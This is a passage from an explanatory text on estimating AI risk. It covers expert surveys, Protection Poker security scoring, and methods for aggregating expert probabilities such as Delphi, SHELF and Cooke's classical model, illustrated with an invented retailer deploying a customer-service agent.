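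The choice of panel can make an even larger difference. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower. The organisers chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap between ordinary panels should be smaller.

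Selection probably raised the Delphi figures somewhat, because some experts nominated themselves and all of them rated the risks they had chosen to work on. But superforecasters don't always give lower probabilities than experts. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median superforecaster gave the major harm event 70%, compared with the experts' 62%. The 0.3% also came from AI experts, so the relevant difference would have to be between AI experts in general and people who specialise in AI risk, rather than between experts and superforecasters.

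The two studies also differed in question format and in how they summarized the answers. The Delphi study reports means, which a few very high estimates can raise a lot, while the forecasting panel reports medians, which those estimates hardly affect. If eight of ten experts say 1% and the other two say 80%, the mean is 16.8% and the median is 1%.

Having five boxes to fill in may also have encouraged people to put something in each. Someone with no idea what to expect might give every level 20 points, which is close to the highest Delphi result. People who saw fault trees gave a branch more importance when it was split in two, and splitting harm into levels could have a similar effect. But the experts' estimates varied between risks and fell in the second scenario, and at least one expert used figures as small as 0.1%, so they weren't simply dividing their points evenly.

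Different expectations about AI progress explain less. When the institute asked its experts to assume rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, their median probability of a catastrophe by that year rose only to 1%. When they assumed slow progress, it was 0.08%.

Saeri and colleagues accept that their definition of catastrophe is more lenient, that their experts may be less well calibrated than forecasters, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. They still preferred specialists, because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that general forecasters lack. That is a good reason to trust the panel's ranking of risks more than its percentages.

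They also argue that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. The Metaculus question they cite is about AI causing 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. Their own death threshold is 1,000 times as high, so similar answers to the two questions wouldn't show that the Delphi percentages are accurate.

The researchers describe those percentages as a summary of what experts believe, and 10% as a reference level for comparing risks. Yet they conclude that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be "intolerable" under many risk-governance frameworks. In GlobeNewswire, co-author Neil Thompson made the same comparison with nuclear power and aviation. The comparison holds only if the percentages are roughly right as probabilities, and the researchers don't claim that they are.

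## Scoring risks with Protection Poker

Spreading 100 points over five levels of harm takes time, and a software team that plans new work every two weeks would struggle to do it for every feature. In Protection Poker, the team votes a few times and multiplies the results to get a security score for a planned feature. The score is quick to produce because it isn't a probability or a sum of money, but that also makes it easy to misread.

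Protection Poker's procedure comes from Planning Poker, a card version of Wideband Delphi that software teams use to estimate work. A customer representative explains a feature, and the team discusses it. Each person privately picks a card for the effort it will take, and everyone reveals their cards at once. Those with the lowest and highest cards explain their choices, and the team votes again until it agrees, usually within two rounds. The cards typically run 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 20, 40 and 100. They have no unit, so people choose one by comparing the feature with work the team has already done. The gaps between cards widen because people estimate small jobs better than large ones, and there is no need to argue over whether a job is a 40 or a 46.

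The main benefit of these sessions may be the conversation rather than the estimate. Laurie Williams, who had taken part in more than a dozen of them in companies, attributed 70% of their value to the conversation, 20% to the estimate, and 10% to the team's sense of ownership of the estimate. Williams and colleagues designed Protection Poker to produce the same kind of conversation about security.

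### A round on the record look-up

In Protection Poker, the team estimates how easy a new feature would make an attack and how valuable the data or process behind that feature is, instead of estimating effort. The suggested cards are 1, 5, 8, 13, 20, 40 and 100. In this invented round, the retailer's team scores the feature that lets the agent read a customer's past orders.

1. The team calibrates the ends of both scales. For ease of attack, a page of opening hours gets a 1, and a form that lets anyone change an order without logging in gets a 100. For value, a table of parcel sizes gets a 1 and stored payment details get a 100.
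2. The product manager explains the feature, and the team discusses how someone could misuse it.
3. Each person privately chooses a card for ease of attack.
4. They reveal their cards together: 5, 5, 8, 13, 13 and 40.
5. The record look-up developer explains her 5: a stranger won't have the customer's one-time code. The support supervisor explains her 40: callers regularly talk her staff past security checks. The refund developer then remembers that the agent rereads the chat to decide whether the customer has entered a code.
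6. They vote again, and all six play a 20.
7. They vote on the value of the customer records in the same way, agree on 40, and multiply: 20 × 40 = 800.

The records keep their value of 40 when another feature uses them, so later rounds go faster. Calibration is meant to spread the scores out. As Williams and colleagues put it, "When everything is very valuable, then nothing is very valuable." Their paper gives an example of the result, from which these five rows come:

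| Requirement | Ease of attack | Value of asset | Security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 40 | 20 | 800 |
| 5 | 13 | 13 | 169 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| 6 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The team would examine Requirement 7 most closely, perhaps with a security inspection or extra tests, and would include that work in its effort estimate. The published table also lists Requirement 1 with an ease of 1 and a value of 1,000. This is probably a misprint for 100, since there is no 1,000 card. The extra zero moves Requirement 1 from joint third place to first.

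Protection Poker's first question is about attacks, so the game, like STRIDE, is poorly suited to the false accusation of fraud or to an agent that refunds too freely.

### Exposure, privacy and effort

Researchers in Norway later changed the game. In the version on the website of SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, "exposure" replaces ease of attack. Exposure covers how someone could attack the system, what they could do to the data, and how much skill they would need. The cards are evenly spaced, with values of <10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. When further discussion is pointless, the moderator suggests a value.

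Players consider what an asset is worth to attackers, which affects their motivation, and what it is worth to customers and the business, which affects the damage an attack would do. The value card therefore mixes likelihood with severity. A single card also has to cover attackers who value the asset differently. For example, a customer's address may be worth little to a criminal and a great deal to her violent former partner.

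The Norwegian version also adds up the values of all the assets a feature touches, so the score depends on how finely the team divides them. With an exposure of 30, a customer's record scores 1,200 if the team treats it as one asset worth 40, but 2,400 if the team lists name, address and orders separately, at 20, 40 and 20. In a class exercise at the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT), students calculate the risk with both the sum and the highest single value, then look for large discrepancies in the rankings. The retailer's team could do the same in a spreadsheet.

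Rygge and Jøsang (2018), in *Threat Poker*, offer a relative of the game that separates harm to the company from harm to the people in its data. Players use an ordinary pack of cards, with even cards for security risk and odd cards for privacy risk. Every card has a description. A 4, for example, is a very low security risk, worth solving only if that takes relatively little effort. In a second round, the team estimates the effort of removing the threat, and then calculates:

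> Threat score = 2 × risk level − effort level

The team should solve the threat if the score is about 14 or more, and otherwise ignore it. This rule can contradict the card descriptions. The card for 10 describes a high risk that "must be solved", but if the solution takes a moderate effort of 8, the score is 2 × 10 − 8 = 12, so the team would ignore the threat. A queen counts as 12 and stands for potentially very detrimental consequences, but a threat rated a queen also scores only 12 if the effort to solve it is rated a queen.

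Student teams at the University of Oslo tried the game on an imaginary online pharmacy and found the written descriptions very helpful. They spent most of their time understanding each threat. The last team received ready-made threats and got through more features, but it lost the chance to discover threats of its own.

### What multiplication assumes

The cards in Protection Poker are in the right order, but nobody has shown that the distances between their values are right. Each card is therefore an ordinal score, which gives only rank. Multiplying two such scores can produce a ranking of threats that depends on how someone numbered the cards.

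Suppose the retailer's developers move the code check out of the agent and into ordinary software, and the team lowers the ease of attacking the record look-up from 20 to 5. It gives the refund feature a 13 for both ease and value. Now suppose the same seven cards had been numbered 1 to 7, with everyone choosing the same positions in the pack:

| Feature | Score on the original cards | Score on cards numbered 1 to 7 |
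|---|---|---|
| Record look-up | 5 × 40 = 200 | 2 × 6 = 12 |
| Refunds | 13 × 13 = 169 | 4 × 4 = 16 |

The look-up ranks first with the original numbers and second with the new ones, though nobody has changed their mind about either feature. On the original cards, the records are about 3.1 times as valuable as the refund money (40 ÷ 13), while refunds are 2.6 times as easy to attack (13 ÷ 5), so the look-up scores higher. On the renumbered cards, the records are only 1.5 times as valuable and refunds are twice as easy to attack, so refunds score higher.

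Multiplying every ease card by ten would leave the order of the risks the same, and so would squaring the numbers on both sets of cards. But a change that alters the ratios unevenly can reverse the order. To trust that a risk scoring 200 is greater than one scoring 169, the team has to believe that a 40 is about three times a 13. The original card values came from estimating programming work, where large numbers are spaced far apart to save time, and nothing about attackers or stolen data suggests those gaps.

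Risk matrices have a similar problem. A risk matrix is a grid with levels of likelihood along one side and severity along the other, and each cell has a rating such as "low" or "high". Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a matrix can put very different risks in the same cell and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. When the likelier risks are the less severe ones, using a matrix can be worse than choosing at random.

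In a small invented grid, for example, a likelihood above 50% is high, and so is a loss above $500,000. A risk with one high and one low rating is "medium", and a risk with two low ratings is "low".

| Threat | Likelihood | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | $100,000 | Medium | $60,000 |
| B | 45% | $300,000 | Low | $135,000 |

Threat B has more than twice the expected loss of Threat A but a lower rating. Threat A is rated "medium" because it is just over one boundary, and the grid doesn't reflect how far Threat B is from being harmless.

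Engineers have made the same criticism of the risk priority number, which is used in failure mode and effects analysis. A team lists the ways a product or process could fail, scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs, and for how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the three scores. A dangerous failure with scores of 9, 2 and 4 gets 72, which is lower than the 75 for a nuisance with scores of 3, 5 and 5. Only 120 of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are possible results. In 2019, the joint handbook of the American and German car industry associations replaced the risk priority number with a table of action priorities that puts more weight on severity.

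### When a rough ranking is enough

Protection Poker aims to produce a ranking that helps a team decide where to spend its security effort, according to Tøndel, Jaatun and colleagues (2019) in *Collaborative Security Risk Estimation in Agile Software Development*. The game's developers never claimed that its scores measure absolute risk. Williams and colleagues compare their seven cards with official American guidance that uses only high, medium and low, and leave later trials to test whether the extra levels help.

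This defence is reasonable for many decisions. If the cards in the published example are renumbered from 1 to 7, the five products become 30, 16, 10, 6 and 2, and their order doesn't change. A feature that scores higher than another on both questions will rank above it under any numbering that keeps the cards in order. A team choosing which feature to inspect first will therefore often get the same answer from any sensible set of cards.

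The defence is weaker when a feature is hard to attack but protects something valuable. An ease of 1 and a value of 100 give the same score as an ease of 20 and a value of 5, yet the first could be the theft of the retailer's whole customer database and the second a nuisance. The team also cannot use a score of 800 to decide whether a $10,000 filter is worth buying, because the score is not in dollars.

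The retailer could record both cards beside the product, calculate the ranking again with the cards numbered 1 to 7, and treat features that change places as tied. It could also score a feature before and after a design change. Lecture slides from RIT describe assessing the change in risk as more sound than relying on the final numbers. The fall in ease from 20 to 5 shows that the team expects the new code check to help, even if a 5 has no fixed meaning.

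### Evidence from classrooms and companies

The first trial took place in a software engineering class of about 50 undergraduates at North Carolina State University, who had heard one 50-minute lecture on security. They spent 40 minutes looking for weaknesses in a deliberately vulnerable health records program, then 15 minutes giving each weakness points for ease and value. Protection Poker is meant for scoring features that have not yet been built, but the students scored flaws they had already found in finished software.

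Disagreements over the scores led students to go back to their computers and look for more flaws. Teaching assistants normally expected students to learn one or two of five general security lessons, such as never trusting user input, but this time all five came up consistently. This is encouraging, but it is only the instructors' impression of one class compared with earlier ones. Nobody tested the students or checked whether their scores ranked the worst flaws first.

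A pilot at the software company Red Hat began in October 2008. NC State announced that the pilot had already identified vulnerabilities and kept them out of the company's software, but gave no figures. Chris Wysopal of the security company Veracode said in Dark Reading (2009) that he liked the interactive format but wanted someone with security expertise to take part. Williams and colleagues consider an expert useful but not essential. The published accounts don't settle this, because they don't compare the pilot with an ordinary review, with or without an expert.

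Tøndel and colleagues collected much more detail from three settings. Six teams of Norwegian students, 34 people in total, used the exposure version on real projects for outside customers over about three months. Sixteen teams in a graduate security course at North Carolina State used the original version on new features for a medical records system. People from industry played the exposure version in single sessions at three companies and a security conference. The researchers included Williams and two of the people who developed the Norwegian version, so they were partly evaluating their own game.

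| Group | Answers | Would like to use it in future | Would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian student teams, end of project | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Graduate security students | 46 | 38 | 3 |
| Industry participants | 21 | 12 | 2 |

Participants' behavior was less encouraging than their feedback. The researchers invited the Norwegian teams to keep playing after a supervised session, but only one team did, and only once. In 2019, more than ten years after the game's invention, the researchers weren't aware of any team that had adopted it.

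One reason was time. In supervised sessions of 50 to 70 minutes, teams scored two or three assets and at most three features. One team scored no features because its project was an algorithm and it found features hard to identify. Scoring a single asset could take as long as 17 minutes. The sessions were this slow even though the researchers had skipped part of the calibration and the facilitator had suggested compromise values to speed things up. Because of those suggestions, the teams' agreement was partly the facilitator's work. Later rounds should be quicker, since asset values carry over, but company representatives said their planning meetings were already full.

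The researchers suggest valuing the assets beforehand and playing only for larger groups of features. They expect few teams to play in every planning meeting. The retailer has one launch to prepare for, so a single long session might be acceptable.

The effect on the software is harder to judge. The Norwegian students generally didn't think the game had made their software more secure, but four of the six projects had few security problems to begin with. The five students who thought it had improved security were all on the two teams with real security concerns, though even those teams generally didn't report fewer security defects.

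Of the 46 graduate students, 37 agreed that the game would improve security and none disagreed. The students were studying security and working on software that holds patients' records, so they had more security problems to find. Around 10% of them said they hadn't fully taken part. In industry, 16 of 21 expected an improvement, but most had only just tried the game. Nobody compared the number of vulnerabilities in software built with and without it.

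The best-supported benefit is the discussion. Observers saw people in one company contribute after saying they knew little about security. Graduate students reported that the game had exposed problems and led them to change their planned features. But the teams often recorded only a score, without the reasoning behind it. Some students never understood the scale. One said "you did not know if a '100' was Armageddon" or just something to look into. Dominant or passive members also affected the mood in three of the six Norwegian teams.

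None of these trials tested whether a meeting of the same length without cards would have produced equally good discussions. The retailer should at least have someone take notes, because the score of 800 doesn't show why people changed their votes. In the invented round above, they did so because they were reminded that the agent checks the code itself.

### Does the voting make estimates more accurate?

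None of these trials compared Protection Poker scores with later attacks or flaws, so they give no evidence about the scores' accuracy. Planning Poker is easier to test, because a team soon finds out how long a job took.

*Planning Poker*, by Haugen and Moløkken-Østvold, describes a team of 8 to 12 developers building an ordering system for home broadband. For two releases, the team estimated task times in an ordinary discussion, where someone volunteered a figure and the others agreed or objected. For the next two, it used Planning Poker. The median error fell from 33% of the actual time to 25%, but estimates improved only for familiar tasks. This table gives the median error, with the number of tasks in brackets. A "pair day" is a day's work by two programmers working together.

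| Type of task | Ordinary discussion | Planning Poker |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, under 2 pair days | 42% (30) | 25% (21) |
| Familiar, 2 pair days or more | 25% (14) | 0% (16) |
| Unfamiliar, under 2 pair days | 50% (4) | 80% (7) |
| Unfamiliar, 2 pair days or more | 40% (3) | 58% (6) |

Only 20 tasks were unfamiliar, so the apparent harm there could easily be due to chance. The gain on familiar tasks is based on more tasks, but the team always used Planning Poker second, when it knew its system better and had more practice at estimating, so it might have improved anyway. The team also overestimated more with Planning Poker, by 26% of the actual time on average, compared with 8% before.

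A second study, in Norway, had a better design. In the same four two-week periods, a team of four to six developers used Planning Poker for half its tasks, and one person estimated each of the other tasks. *Know when to hold 'em, know when to fold 'em* (Haugen and Moløkken-Østvold, 2006) found that the agreed estimates were more accurate and less optimistic than a mechanical combination of the same people's individual estimates. So in this team, talking after the first vote gave better estimates than combining the votes alone.

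Yet Molokken-Ostvold and Haugen report in *Combining Estimates with Planning Poker* that the individuals who estimated the control tasks did about as well as the groups. One likely explanation is that someone who knows a job well can estimate it without a group. Both results come from one small team.

Given these findings, the retailer has little reason to expect accurate scores for its agent. Few people on the team have seen an attack with hidden instructions, so the threat is more like the unfamiliar tasks. Developers also learn within weeks that a job they estimated at two days took four, but a team can score a feature 40 for ease of attack and go years without learning whether the score was right.

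In the Norwegian study, the discussion may also have changed the work. Developers deleted about twice as many control statements, the parts of a program that decide what it does next, in the tasks estimated with Planning Poker. They may have been simplifying the code after talking about it, which would help explain why some of those tasks overran. A security discussion can likewise make its own estimate out of date. When explaining a card leads the retailer's developers to move the code check, the customers' records become safer and the 20 for ease of attack no longer applies.

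## Combining individual judgements into a group estimate

In Protection Poker, a team votes until everyone plays the same card, but a team that wants a probability often ends up with several different answers. Suppose the retailer's product manager runs a session to estimate how likely it is that someone steals the whole customer database through the agent in its first year. The other five write down their answers before anyone speaks. These figures are invented.

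| Person | Probability |
|---|---|
| Privacy lawyer | 0.1% |
| Refund developer | 0.5% |
| Tester | 1% |
| Support supervisor | 5% |
| Record look-up developer | 20% |

A group can discuss the question until it agrees on one figure, or someone can calculate a figure from the members' individual estimates. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, call the first method behavioural aggregation and the second mathematical aggregation. An agreed figure can take account of reasons that no formula includes, but an outsider can't tell whether the group was persuaded by the best argument or gave in to its most stubborn member. Anyone can check a calculated figure, but it may be one that nobody in the group believes. Members don't have to agree with the calculated figure, but they do have to commit to the calculation rule beforehand, which stops them from picking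 whichever rule gives the answer they like.

### Four procedures

**Delphi** keeps people apart and lets them exchange reasons in writing:

1. The facilitator sends everyone the question and the evidence.
2. Each person returns an estimate with written reasons.
3. The facilitator circulates a summary of the answers and reasons, without names.
4. Everyone estimates again, for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers settle.
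5. The facilitator calculates the group's figure from the last round.

A three-round study typically takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), although six people in one office could do it on paper in an afternoon. Because the experts never meet, OTexts' *The Delphi method* makes the facilitator responsible for passing on important information. Suppose the record look-up developer wrote 20% because the agent logs in to the database with an account that can read every record. The median and range alone would show the other four an outlier without explaining it, so the summary also needs to include her reason. They can then check the account. In this example they do, and the second-round answers are 1%, 2%, 5%, 8% and 15%.

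**Wideband Delphi** adds meetings to the Delphi method. The group discusses the question and its assumptions, and then everyone fills in a form privately. The coordinator shows the spread of answers without names, the group discusses the points on which they differ most, and everyone fills in a new form. They repeat this until the answers are close enough to use. Planning Poker is faster, but everyone can see who gave each estimate.

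**IDEA** stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. People investigate the question alone and make a first private estimate. They then see everyone's answers without names, discuss them, and privately make a second estimate. The facilitator calculates the result from the second estimates. The discussion is meant to share evidence and clear up ambiguous wording. As *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* explains, the group doesn't seek consensus, and scores stay anonymous in both rounds. Preparation can also improve the questions. For *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates*, experts on African wildlife attended an hour-long online meeting before making any estimates, and their comments often led the organisers to regroup the species.

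For a quantity, IDEA asks four questions. The supervisor might answer them like this for 100 retailers using the same agent with the same safeguards:

| Question | Her answer |
|---|---|
| Realistically, what is the lowest number that would disclose a customer's details in the first year? | 10 |
| Realistically, what is the highest? | 35 |
| What is your best estimate? | 20 |
| How confident are you that the true number is between your lowest and highest? | 60% |

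Asking for the extremes first is meant to stop people from fixing on a best guess and adding a little on either side. The last question lets people choose their own level of confidence, and the analyst then converts their ranges to a common level. To get an 80% range, the analyst stretches each side of the respondent's 60% range by a factor of 80/60, which gives about 7 to 40. For the probability of a single event, people usually answer only the first three questions.

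**SHELF**, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, ends with an agreed answer. The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed it mainly for uncertain quantities, such as what the theft of the database would cost:

1. The facilitator gives everyone the same file of evidence and some practice in judging probabilities.
2. Each person privately writes down a plausible range, a median and quartiles (the values that divide the range into four equally likely parts).
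3. The facilitator shows everyone's judgements as curves, and people explain their differences.
4. The group agrees on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion.
5. The facilitator fits a curve to the agreed values and tells the group what it implies.

The imaginary observer matters because the lawyer and the developer may never agree on the cost themselves. They may still agree that someone who had heard them both would put the median at $15 million, with quartiles of $8 million and $28 million. A lognormal (a standard skewed curve) through those values gives a 5% chance of a cost above about $70 million. If that surprises the group, it can revise the quartiles. SHELF depends heavily on the facilitator, because a senior person who dominates the discussion can also shape the group's idea of what is impartial.

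### Does Delphi beat an ordinary group?

Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed experiments comparing Delphi with other ways of combining judgements. Delphi did better than a plain average of separate answers in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. Compared with unstructured group discussion, it did better in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. They found no consistent evidence that Delphi does better than other structured procedures, so a method like the nominal group technique might work equally well.

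These counts don't show how much better Delphi was. The laboratory versions were also often simpler than a real Delphi, with different kinds of participants and less detailed feedback, so the counts combine results from rather different procedures. Convergence between rounds doesn't show that Delphi is working either, since people may change their estimates because they read a good reason or only because they saw the median.

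More recent support comes mainly from research on IDEA. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* cites research in which sharing information made Delphi-style forecasts more accurate, and early studies in which IDEA did well compared with prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that IDEA has also helped people predict which research findings will hold up when someone repeats the study, though this claim comes from people who helped develop IDEA. For the retailer, the evidence favours making private estimates, exchanging reasons, and then making second private estimates, but it doesn't favour any one of the named procedures that include these steps.

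### Three averages of the same five answers

Three of the four procedures can leave the team with several answers, which it can average in different ways. The **arithmetic mean** is the sum of the probabilities divided by five. The **median** is the middle answer. To find the **geometric mean of odds**, the team converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the odds together, takes the fifth root, and converts the result back into a probability.

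> (0.001 × 0.005 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.25)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0146
>
> 0.0146 / (1 + 0.0146) ≈ 1.4%

If the theft would cost $20 million, the choice of rule changes the expected loss about fivefold:

| Rule | First round | Expected loss | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | $200,000 | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.4% | $290,000 | 4.2% |
| Arithmetic mean | 5.3% | $1.06 million | 6.2% |

The median is the safest choice if some answers may be errors or deliberate distortions. If the look-up developer had typed 20 when she meant 2, or had exaggerated to get her fix approved, the median would still be 1%. But it would also still be 1% if she had written 90% because she had proof of a break-in.

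The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of the five has understood the system correctly and the team doesn't know which. Each answer then has a one-in-five chance of being the right one to use, and the overall probability is their average. With five people, the mean can't fall below a fifth of the highest answer, so one person's warning always affects the result. But a 20% estimate made carelessly would also contribute four of the 5.3 percentage points.

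The geometric mean of odds suits people who disagree by factors of ten, because it treats the step from odds of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 as the same size as the step from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. It also gives the same result whether people update on new evidence before or after combining their answers. Suppose a security test gives a result that is ten times as likely if the theft is going to happen as if it isn't, so everyone's odds should rise tenfold. With the arithmetic mean, the team gets 24% if all five update their first-round answers before averaging, but 36% if it updates the first-round average of 5.3% directly. The geometric mean of odds gives about 13% either way. Its weakness is that a single answer of 0% makes the group's estimate 0%, whatever the others think.

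Taking the geometric mean of odds instead of probabilities matters when some of the probabilities are high. Colson and Cooke (2017) calculate in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that the geometric mean of 1% and 99% is about 10%. The geometric mean for the chance that the event does not happen is also about 10%, but the two should add up to 100%. Using odds gives 50% for both.

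### When one high estimate should survive

The three rules gave much closer results in the second round, because the others had learned what the look-up developer knew. The team should therefore ask a member who gives a high answer to explain it before choosing an average. If she misread the question, she can correct her answer. If she knows something about the system, the others should check it. If she gives 20% to every threat, the figure probably reflects her general outlook more than this database.

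If nobody can check her reason before the launch, the team should report her estimate and reason beside the group figure, and use the arithmetic mean for any decision that depends on a single number. Underestimating a threat that could ruin the retailer does more harm than checking one database account unnecessarily. This argument is weaker for small, frequent losses, because the team will soon see who was right.

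### Averaging ranges

Combining ranges takes more care than combining single probabilities. Suppose one expert is 90% sure a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the endpoints gives a range from 5 to 6, which neither expert considers likely. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) uses this example and calls averaging endpoints a "very common and rather severe mistake". Averaging the two probability distributions instead would spread the result over both ranges.

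Averaging experts' medians can give a very different estimate from taking the median of their combined distributions. An American study asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their combined distributions was close to 200.

### Cooke's classical model

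All these rules treat everyone equally, but Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to people who do well on test questions whose answers the analyst knows or soon will. For each question, a person gives three values: one with a 5% chance that the truth is lower, a median, and one with a 5% chance that the truth is higher. These divide the possible answers into four bins with probabilities *p* of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Over many questions, the share of true answers in each bin should be close to that bin's probability.

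The **calibration score** measures how well the actual shares, *s*, fit. With *N* questions, the analyst calculates

> T = 2N × sum over the four bins of s × ln(s / p)

and then the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is at least as large as *T*. The score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated person would fit this badly through bad luck.

The **information score** rewards narrow ranges. If *r* is the share of a question's full range that a bin takes up, the score is

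> I = average over the questions of [sum over the four bins of p × ln(p / r)]

The full range covers everyone's values and the true answer, plus 10% at each end. On a scale fixed at 0 to 100, someone who answers 5, 15 and 25 scores 1.22, and someone who answers 10, 30 and 60 scores 0.41.

Each person's weight is proportional to calibration × information, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined estimate the best score on the test questions. Here are invented results for three of the retailer's team after ten questions:

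| Person | True answers in each bin | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support supervisor | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 59% |
| Record look-up developer | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 41% |
| Refund developer | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.22 | 0.002 | 0 |

Six of the ten true answers fell outside the refund developer's ranges, when only about one should have. His ranges were the narrowest, but that can't make up for a calibration score hundreds of times lower than the supervisor's.

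Small differences in calibration are less informative. Hanea and Nane describe two experts with the same bin counts as the supervisor and the look-up developer. The two experts gave identical ranges, but four of one expert's medians were exactly right. A correct answer equal to the median counts as below it, so that expert scored 0.39 and the other 0.83.

### Do the weights help on new questions?

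*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that Cooke's method beat equal weights in 44 of 45 early studies when analysts tested it on the same questions that had set the weights. The paper also notes that this test favours the method in two ways, by reusing the questions and by judging the result with the method's own formula.

Tests on new questions are harder, because the true answers to the questions that matter seldom become known. Robert Clemen instead removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and scored them on the missing question. Cooke's weights performed better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Colson and Cooke argue that this procedure is biased. For example, if one expert gives heads an 80% chance, another gives it 20%, and the coin lands equally often on each side, both experts deserve equal weight.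 Removing one tails result gives the first expert four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast is then scored on that tails result.

Colson and Cooke calculated weights from about 80% of the test questions and scored them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. A study with ten questions has 45 such splits, each leaving two questions for scoring. Performance weights had the better combined score in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen about once in 1,000 times if the methods were equally good. Cooke and colleagues later extended the analysis to 49 studies, and performance weights scored better in 42.

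The advantage of performance weights comes from narrower ranges. They were slightly worse calibrated on new questions, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights, but in the 33 studies they were about twice as informative. Two questions can reveal only crude errors in calibration, so a combination with narrow ranges can score higher without being more accurate. For a serious risk, a range that is too narrow may also do more damage than one that is too wide. However, Cooke and colleagues found that the medians of performance-weighted combinations were closer to the truth than those of equally weighted ones.

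Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, doubt that weighting experts unequally brings significant benefits, because valid measures of expertise are hard to construct. They consider ten test questions too few and estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements (cited in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, 2020). A 2015 reply with the same title as their paper objects that they ignored extensive public data on how experts perform.

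Those data do show that experts differ by more than luck. Cooke and colleagues shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel, 1,000 times per study. If only chance separated the experts, the real panel's average calibration should have beaten 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. But the weights for a particular panel can be very unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, analysts calculated the weights from different sets of 13 of the 16 questions. Eight of the 20 experts received some weight from at least one set, and seven of those eight received no weight from some sets and all of it from others.

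A newer objection is that the calibration formula assumes the test questions are independent. Analysts often ask about the same quantity in several regions or years, so one surprise can make an expert wrong on all of those questions. In simulations from *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026), a test meant to reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. About three-quarters of the 530 experts in the 49 studies failed that test, so some of them may have been better calibrated than their scores suggest.

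Although Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both large comparisons, these comparisons are still the best evidence available. They support using performance weights when a panel has good test questions and estimates similar quantities.

### Test questions for rare AI harms

The theft of the database is a yes-or-no event, while the major applications of Cooke's model have all dealt with continuous quantities. A version for event probabilities exists, but Hanea and Nane say it has seldom been used and needs many more test questions. Rephrasing the event as a count doesn't fully solve this. In their example, an expert's best estimate is that one of ten coral reefs will become diseased. The only lower number is zero, so the expert can't give a sensible lower limit. Someone who expects one theft among 1,000 retailers has the same problem.

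Outcomes provide very little evidence about who estimates rare events well. Suppose one person gives each of 100 unrelated events a 1% chance, another gives each 0.1%, and none of them happens. The chance of seeing no events was 37% if the first person was right and 90% if the second was. The team would need estimates for about 300 such events, none of which happened, before the 1% figure looked doubtful by the usual 5% standard.

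Questions about AI are probably related, because a single new AI model could change the answers to dozens of them. Calleo calculates that if every pair of test questions has a correlation of at least 0.25 on the statistical model's underlying scale, even an unlimited number of them provides no more information than about 15 independent questions.

Predictions about common events are easier to test. The retailer could ask everyone to predict next month's false refund claims, with a range, and compare the answers with the support desk's records. Hanea and Nane think the best test questions ask for predictions on the same subject and in the same format as the real questions, because skill at one kind of judgement may not carry over to another. Testing people on refund claims would show whose ranges are much too narrow, but not who understands how an attacker might reach the database.

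For AI misuse, Lorenz and Fritz propose testing estimators by having them predict how often AI agents succeed at published cybersecurity tasks. They tested panels of language models that played the experts in a Delphi. Each panel saw other agents' results and predicted the result of an agent that had been left out. Panels built from two leading commercial models were wrong by about 5 percentage points on average, but the true value fell within the panellists' ranges only 39–80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz consider success on this test necessary for trusting an estimator, but don't claim it is sufficient. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the missing agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. A frontier AI developer also has to judge a system better than any it has seen whenever it estimates the harm its next model could do.

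## Estimating AI misuse scenarios step by step

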